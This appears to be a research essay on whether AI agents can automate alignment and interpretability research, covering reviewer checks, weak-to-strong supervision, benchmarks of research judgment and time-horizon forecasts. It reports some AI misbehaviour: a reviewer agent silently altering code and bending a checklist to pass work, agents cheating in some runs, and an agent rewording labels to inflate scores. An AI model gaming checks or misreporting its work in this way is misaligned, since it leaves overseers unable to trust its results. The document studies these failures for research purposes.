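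The reviewer's own behavior needs checking too. When Bai and colleagues told MechEvalAgent to copy a project's code exactly and rerun it, it sometimes ran only certain functions or changed the copy without saying so. It also tended to avoid negative feedback and to use ambiguities in the checklist to justify a pass. A person who reads only that the code runs and the numbers match could miss all of this. As an inexpensive safeguard, Bai and colleagues suggest running the reviewer several times and having a person look at the items on which its verdicts differ. Repeated runs won't catch a mistake that the reviewer makes every time.

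Researchers could also test the reviewer thoroughly once and then trust it within known limits. To be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of bad outputs, they would need to show it 59 known bad outputs and see it catch them all. If confirming that an output is bad takes 2.2 hours, confirming all 59 would take about 130 hours. They could save time by planting errors in sound projects, but planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

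A large laboratory that spread the 130 hours of testing its reviewer over 1,000 projects would spend less than eight minutes on each, so it could save a great deal of time. But the researchers would have to repeat the test whenever a new model changed the mistakes that the agents or the reviewer made. A small group that completed only 50 projects between upgrades would spend 2.6 hours per project on testing, longer than the experts took to review an agent's project themselves.

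## Does success here predict success at open-ended alignment research?

If agents became reliable at interpretability and their work took little time to check, a laboratory would want to know whether it could trust them with the rest of alignment research. Research is easier to hand over if it has a score that tracks what researchers want, if mistakes are found before they do damage, and if a person can judge the finished result.

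| Work | Does it have a score? | Does the score track the goal? | Do errors become visible? | Can a person judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a model on safety benchmarks | Yes | Partly | Often, on a new benchmark | Usually |
| Labeling features | Yes | Loosely | If someone tests near misses | Usually |
| Explaining a circuit | Mostly where a published answer exists | Doubtful | Seldom | An expert can, in hours |
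| Finding a planted problem | Yes | Unknown for natural problems | At once | Yes |
| Choosing between research proposals | Only agreement with experts | Unknown | Years later, if ever | Experts often disagree |
| Judging whether a future model is safe | No | No score to assess | Perhaps only after deployment | Not reliably |

Three of these rows involve interpretability, so it matters which kind of task an agent succeeds at. When an agent looks for planted problems, there is a clear answer to check its work against. Explaining a new circuit is closer to open-ended research, but it's much harder to tell whether the explanation is right.

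Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes a similar distinction. People evaluate some research only by checking whether a number went up. They evaluate "normal science" by checking whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts anything new, and conceptual research mostly by thinking about the claims. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it, because people have a good record of judging that sort of work. Their record in philosophy and futurism is much weaker.

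### A weak teacher and a strong student

AI agents have had their clearest successes in alignment research when the goal was to raise a measurable score. Anthropic published one such result in April 2026 on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for future AI that people will have to supervise without being able to check all its answers. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. The teacher makes mistakes, so a student that simply copies it will learn them.

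The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the weak teacher's performance, *S* is the student's performance after learning from the teacher, and *C* is the student's performance after training on correct answers. For example, if *W*, *S* and *C* were accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent, the PGR would be 0.5.

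In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents shared their findings and code, and each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. In the invented example, a student with a PGR of 0.97 would be right 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for a PGR of 0.23.

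The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent methods while the people tuned existing ones, and because they worked far more hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test data into practice data, so the 0.97 is probably too high.

Results on other tasks are better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on judging math answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline on code. Another leading method scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. That method relied heavily on the student's ability before training, which was much lower in code than in math.

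The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes it as the agents' most effective method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats that. The failure therefore doesn't show that the method that scored 0.97 stops working in production. Wen and colleagues also suspect that the method failed because they drew out the model's own preferences too crudely. This one trial is weak evidence about production use, although they say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

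### Ten failures with benchmarks

In an August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues tested for this kind of overfitting much more thoroughly. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each failure had three to five benchmarks from different sources. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so agents couldn't succeed by exploiting one easy test.

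The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 percent for flattery to 96 percent for reward hacking. In all ten cases, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents didn't know existed. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and almost always to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. When agents optimized only one benchmark, their results didn't generalize. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs in which they detected cheating.

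Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, given up to eight hours each, also contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Model fees for five agents over that time come to $128, at about $4 an hour each, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at $150 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of computing for experiments or of choosing and validating the benchmarks.

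However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and random error moved each score by about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

In another comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own approach. This suggests that the agents didn't need help choosing a method, but people had chosen the failures and the benchmarks. Agents also stayed close to the literature. 98 percent of their methods for flattery used one published technique.

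One experiment came closer to production than the April trial. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Sonnet had optimized against the same kind of simulated conversations that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether any of the study's gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

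The title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the result well. The agents were good at fixing failures that people had already defined and learned to measure.

### Choosing the next experiment

Open-ended research also takes judgment about which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgment on eight AI development tasks, including selecting training data and protecting a model against adversarial prompts. The model under test and the human experts only described experiments and interpreted the results. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code for both, so differences in coding skill shouldn't affect the comparison.

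Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end processor. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time,

where both times are how long it took to reach the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert finished after 40 hours and the model passed the expert's score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

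Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123. This is strong evidence that a model can choose experiments well when it can see how each one scored.

To find out how much the score helped, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four of the tasks and told the models only that a hidden measure existed. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also too harsh on the models, because the experts in the baseline had seen their scores. Still, a drop of half or more is about what we would expect if much of a model's skill depended on feedback.

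The models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. An interpretability agent faces a similar problem when it must decide which texts would show that a label is wrong.

People were also better at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In interpretability, where scores for single features change a lot between samples, skipping these repeats could produce many false findings.

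A model classified 540 of the AI submissions by originality and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't have one either, so this may not show a limit on AI's ability to do open-ended research. The tasks may not have required that kind of invention, or 40 hours may have been too short for it. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves, so TasteVal doesn't measure whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

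### Judging research that has no score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgment about what to work on by measuring how often they agreed with experienced researchers on which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 out of 100 such tests, so the model did only just better than chance could explain.

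Claude Opus 5 scored near chance, although it had about matched the best expert on the four TasteVal tasks when it could see its scores. The two tests differ in other ways, and 92 pairs is a small sample. But this is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two skills in one model, and it suggests that a model can be good at improving a score without being good at judging research plans.

The researchers' judgments weren't very stable, however. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed with other researchers only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after Baig and colleagues had them talk through their differences and kept only the judgments the researchers felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs with clearly different ratings helped raise it to 77 percent. A model that disagrees with these researchers could still be right, and nobody has carried out all the proposals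 to find out.

*can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a forum post, reports a smaller test that is closer to planning a project. Models saw the main claim of a safety paper and had up to 64 tries to guess the follow-up experiments. Between them, they guessed all eight for one paper but only two of seven for another, and stronger models weren't clearly better. The test covered only four papers, and a model got no credit for a good experiment that the original researchers hadn't run.

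### Which way the inference runs

Success on benchmarks is weak evidence about interpretability, because interpretability has no score that researchers trust as much. An agent that improves a benchmark result has usually at least changed the model's behavior on that benchmark, but a label's score can go up when the agent has only reworded the label, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did 45 times in a row.

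Interpretability could become more like benchmark work. Chen and colleagues got results that generalized by using several benchmarks and keeping another hidden. Researchers could score labels the same way, using near misses, steering and a hidden test. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* proposes judging a tool by how much it helps an auditing agent find known problems, which Sheshadri and colleagues have since done with 56 models. The post warns that this could produce tools that work only on planted problems, and suggests adding problems that people found in released models, such as the flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

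One reader of that post objected that great science develops new concepts, which can't be compared numerically with the old ones. The reply was that a real insight should let the person who has it solve a problem that nobody else can. The dispute over neurons and features gives both sides some support. Researchers who had maximized SAE label scores since 2023 might have spent three years labeling the wrong things. But tests with planted problems showed that generic SAEs rarely helped agents much, even without anyone knowing the right unit of analysis. A score that measures whether a problem got solved seems much safer than one that measures how good an explanation sounds.

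Interpretability is still easier than much of the research that a laboratory would want to delegate next, because its questions are usually clear. An agent can find out whether feature 41424 responds to Galician by writing a few test sentences. To find out whether a much more capable model would hide its goals from us, somebody first has to decide what counts as a goal and which experiments on today's models are relevant. Bowkis and colleagues think people systematically get this kind of judgment wrong. An agent could therefore be excellent at answering clear questions about features without being any good at research that depends on such judgment.

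Failure at interpretability wouldn't prove much about other research either. Agents may fail because their tools give them no useful information, as apparently happened with the SAE output in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. The same agents could do very well on a problem with better measurements.

Success could also help even if the skill doesn't transfer. Carlsmith suggests using automated empirical research to improve the methods for evaluating everything else. For example, agents could test ways of supervising AI, or study how models behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Anthropic similarly hopes that weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weak teacher, could help train agents to judge vaguer work, such as planning a research project. But someone would have to show that the method works on vague tasks too, and one of the agents'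 best methods for chat made the student worse at judging even a fairly clear-cut subject like code.

### What would show transfer

No published experiment seems to test directly whether skill at interpretability carries over to open-ended alignment research. A correlation between the two across models wouldn't be enough to show that it does, because newer models are better at most things and both skills would probably improve together anyway.

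Researchers could run a better test by training two copies of the same model for the same length of time, one on interpretability problems with known answers and the other on ordinary machine learning problems. Both copies would then work on open-ended alignment questions that neither had practiced. If the first copy reached correct conclusions more often, that would be evidence that training on interpretability builds skills useful in the rest of alignment research.

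Graders would need to know the answers without the agents being able to look them up. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after a model's training data ends. Unpublished papers, like those in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, would also work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) offers a useful format for the questions. The agent learns what was known and what remained unexplained, but isn't given a method or the published outcome.

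The questions shouldn't come with a score, because agents can already do well when they have one. Some should have a tempting measure that gives the wrong answer, to test whether the agent notices. In others, the evidence shouldn't settle the matter, and agents should lose marks for overclaiming. Graders shouldn't know which copy wrote which report. If the copy trained on interpretability did better only on questions where a measure was obvious, its skill wouldn't have carried over in the way a laboratory needs.

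The test might also have to wait for better agents, because comparing the two copies can't measure transfer if both fail nearly every question. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) had seven research agents try to reproduce the findings of hidden papers in ten sciences, and found them far from reliable.

The test would also need many questions. If the control copy got half of them right and the other copy got 60 percent, researchers would need to ask each copy nearly 400 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. About 90 would be enough if the other copy got 70 percent right. Giving both copies the same questions should reduce these numbers somewhat. Even with enough questions, the test could include only ones that somebody had already answered, but a laboratory would most want help with unanswered ones.

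## What the pace since 2023 says about timelines

Between May 2023 and December 2026, AI systems went from labeling neurons to running investigations that last for days. Extending that trend to predict when AI will do alignment research without people only makes sense if the milestones measure the same ability.

| Year | What AI did by itself | What people still did | How they checked the result |
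|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Labeled every neuron in GPT-2 XL | Chose the excerpts, wrote the prompts, invented the scoring method | A model predicted activations from the label |
| 2024 | Labeled SAE features in bulk, ran experiments on image models | Trained the dictionaries, chose what to explain | AI judges, synthetic neurons with known answers |
| 2025 | Searched a model for a hidden objective | Planted the objective, built the tools | Comparison with the planted answer |
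| 2026 | Found features for a given concept, labeled neurons by experiment, wrote whole reports | Set the topic, chose the dictionary, decided what to believe | Expert reference features, AI evaluators, hours of human review |

Since 2023, AI has taken over most of the experimental work, but the methods for checking that work have changed much less. Most still depend on an AI judge or on an answer that people already had.

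### Do the headline figures measure one thing?

Almost everything changed between the 2023 estimate that about 1.7 percent of neurons are interpretable and the 2026 estimate of roughly 90 percent, so the difference is not good evidence of a fiftyfold improvement.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Explainer | GPT-4, reading fixed excerpts | An audit at Goodfire with newer tools |
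| Unit | A whole neuron | One sign of a neuron's activation |
| Test | Does the label predict the activations? | Does the unit have one main job? |
| Threshold | A cutoff score | A judgment about weak activations and what counts as one job |

Any of these differences can change the figure a lot. Published shares of well-explained neurons from the 2023 project alone range from a third of a percent to 1.7 percent, a fivefold difference for the same subject model and explainer. When Huang and colleagues changed only the test, even the best labels looked much worse. The figure also depends on whether it counts signs or neurons. If 90 percent of signs have one main job, and a neuron's two signs are independent, both signs would have one main job in only 81 percent of neurons.

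A fair comparison would use the same neurons, excerpts, judge and cutoff, and replace only GPT-4 with a 2026 model. Bills and colleagues released their code and data, so this would be fairly easy. The new model's training data might include the published labels, but researchers could avoid that problem by retraining GPT-2 from a different random starting point to get neurons that nobody has labeled. Nobody seems to have published such a rerun.

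The closest example in interpretability is the feature search by Tan and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and the newer Opus 5 attempted the same 20 tasks in the same software. The overall score rose from 62.6 to 65.4, but this gain, like the one in steering, is within the variation between runs. METR's pilot found a clear gain from a newer model on a fixed task, but that task was to speed up a training script rather than do interpretability research.

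### Where the progress came from

Stronger general models account for some of the improvement. In 2023, more capable explainers already scored higher using the same method.

Better tools also account for some of the pace. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with its pipeline and Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same pipeline would have cost $8,500, so most of the saving didn't depend on choosing the cheapest model, though falling prices may have contributed. Other improvements to tools corrected mistakes, as with a neuron for the Titanic that Cammarata describes. It seemed to have several unrelated functions because the tool looked only at the preceding text. The text that followed showed that in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next.

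More experiments don't necessarily help. In Tan and colleagues' test, Opus 5 tried about 80 candidate features per investigation and Claude Sonnet 5 about 14, yet their overall scores were nearly the same (65.4 and 65.0).

The third source of progress was a change in what researchers try to label. They moved from neurons to SAE features, and some are now moving back to neurons, with more attention to what a neuron contributes to the output. Labels can improve a lot when researchers choose better what to label, even if the explainer is no more capable. This kind of progress is very hard to extrapolate, because the next change could come next month or in five years. It could also make many existing labels obsolete.

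Some of the improvement came from subject models becoming easier to explain, rather than from better explainers, tools or questions. Bills and colleagues found that training models with different activation functions raised label scores, and Cammarata credits newer architectures with making neurons much easier to interpret.

### Does general capability predict interpretability skill?

If interpretability skill followed general capability, we could use forecasts of general AI progress to predict it. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between their scores and an index of general capability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, but they compared only four models.

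| Model | General index | Overall interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.57 |

The order matches except that the bottom two models are swapped. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80.

If four models were ranked at random, the correlation would be at least this high one time in six. The four models have similar scores on the general index. Sol, one of the two models out of order, ran in different software from the others. Kimi K3, which had the best interpretability score, wasn't in the comparison.

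The correlation was 1.00 for choosing features that respond to the right texts and 0.40 for choosing features that steer the model. If this difference held up, it would mean that general progress improves the easier skill more reliably. Four models are too few to establish that, but the result is a reason to repeat the comparison with twenty.

### METR's time horizons

The most widely used measure of general progress is METR's time horizon. To calculate it, METR gives AI agents tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, and the agent usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

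In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that continued, the horizon after *m* months would be

27 hours × 2^(*m*/3.6),

or about 270 hours after a year, nearly seven working weeks.

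Suppose explaining a circuit takes researchers 1,000 hours. At this pace, the horizon would reach 1,000 hours in about 19 months, in mid-2028. If it instead doubled every seven months, the trend METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, it would reach 1,000 hours at the end of 2029.

These dates depend much more on the doubling time than on whether 27 hours is exactly right. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Systematic errors in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that is only about four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

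The human times need this kind of checking because, in the set of tasks METR introduced in January 2026, it measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people. Those tasks would then take an ordinary expert longer than METR's figures, and recent progress would be faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

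*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January prediction that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model was already at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though it comes from a different set of tasks, so the forecast may have been better than it looked in March.

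### Why this doesn't give a date for open-ended research

METR can calculate a time horizon only if it can tell whether an agent succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its standard tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. There is no such criterion for a circuit that nobody has explained. We could estimate how long a person would take to explain it, but we couldn't plot the agent's success rate.

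A 50 percent success rate is also much less useful when nobody can check the answers. On a task with a reliable test, an agent can make four attempts and keep one that passes. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance, at least one would succeed 94 percent of the time. On tasks near its horizon, however, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on that last third was 50 percent per attempt, four attempts would solve about 65 percent of all the tasks. Without a test, a researcher would still have to work out which of the four answers, if any, is right.

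Agents may also be improving fastest on work that is easiest to check, since developers can train them on it by rewarding correct answers. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

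The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design result is more relevant to our question than another doubling on software tasks, because designing an evaluation is close to what an alignment researcher does. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

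### The case for short timelines

The best argument for short timelines is that a skill far behind another can still reach the other's current level quickly if both grow at the same rate. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, starting from different levels. If agents' time horizon for interpretability were 30 times shorter than for software but doubled just as fast, interpretability would be less than 18 months behind.

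Progress could also speed up further. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already accelerating AI research, and Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. The resulting agents might also have much better judgment. Interpretability can also have some of the advantages of software, because researchers can train agents on planted problems.

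### The case for long timelines

The best argument for long timelines is that progress seems to be slower on real, messy work than on benchmarks, so the gap between the two is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on internal use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October.

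That slower growth matters more than the size of the gap, since even a factor of 41 is only about 19 months of progress at METR's rate. But four months is a short time to measure growth. Naam also estimated the METR horizons from models' scores on a general capability index, so they aren't direct measurements. And some internal tasks may be impossible, which could make an agent's horizon look very short. If no one can complete 15 percent of requests, an agent has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall.

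Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In interpretability, people still decide what to believe, as they did in 2023. They also proposed the major changes in what to label.

### What to look for by the end of 2027

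METR's evaluation-design test would be worth repeating, because agents can't see a score while they work and the judges would know whether they want to use the results. If METR's staff found, say, a quarter of the AI-designed evaluations useful by late 2027, that would be evidence for short timelines. The evidence would be stronger if agents could also explain circuits whose answers researchers had withheld, and experts accepted most of the explanations after a brief review.

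Long timelines would look more likely if the software horizon reached about 270 hours and METR's staff still found almost none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Slower growth in the software horizon would also favor long timelines. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach only about 90 hours by November 2027 rather than 270, so a year should be enough to tell the two trends apart.
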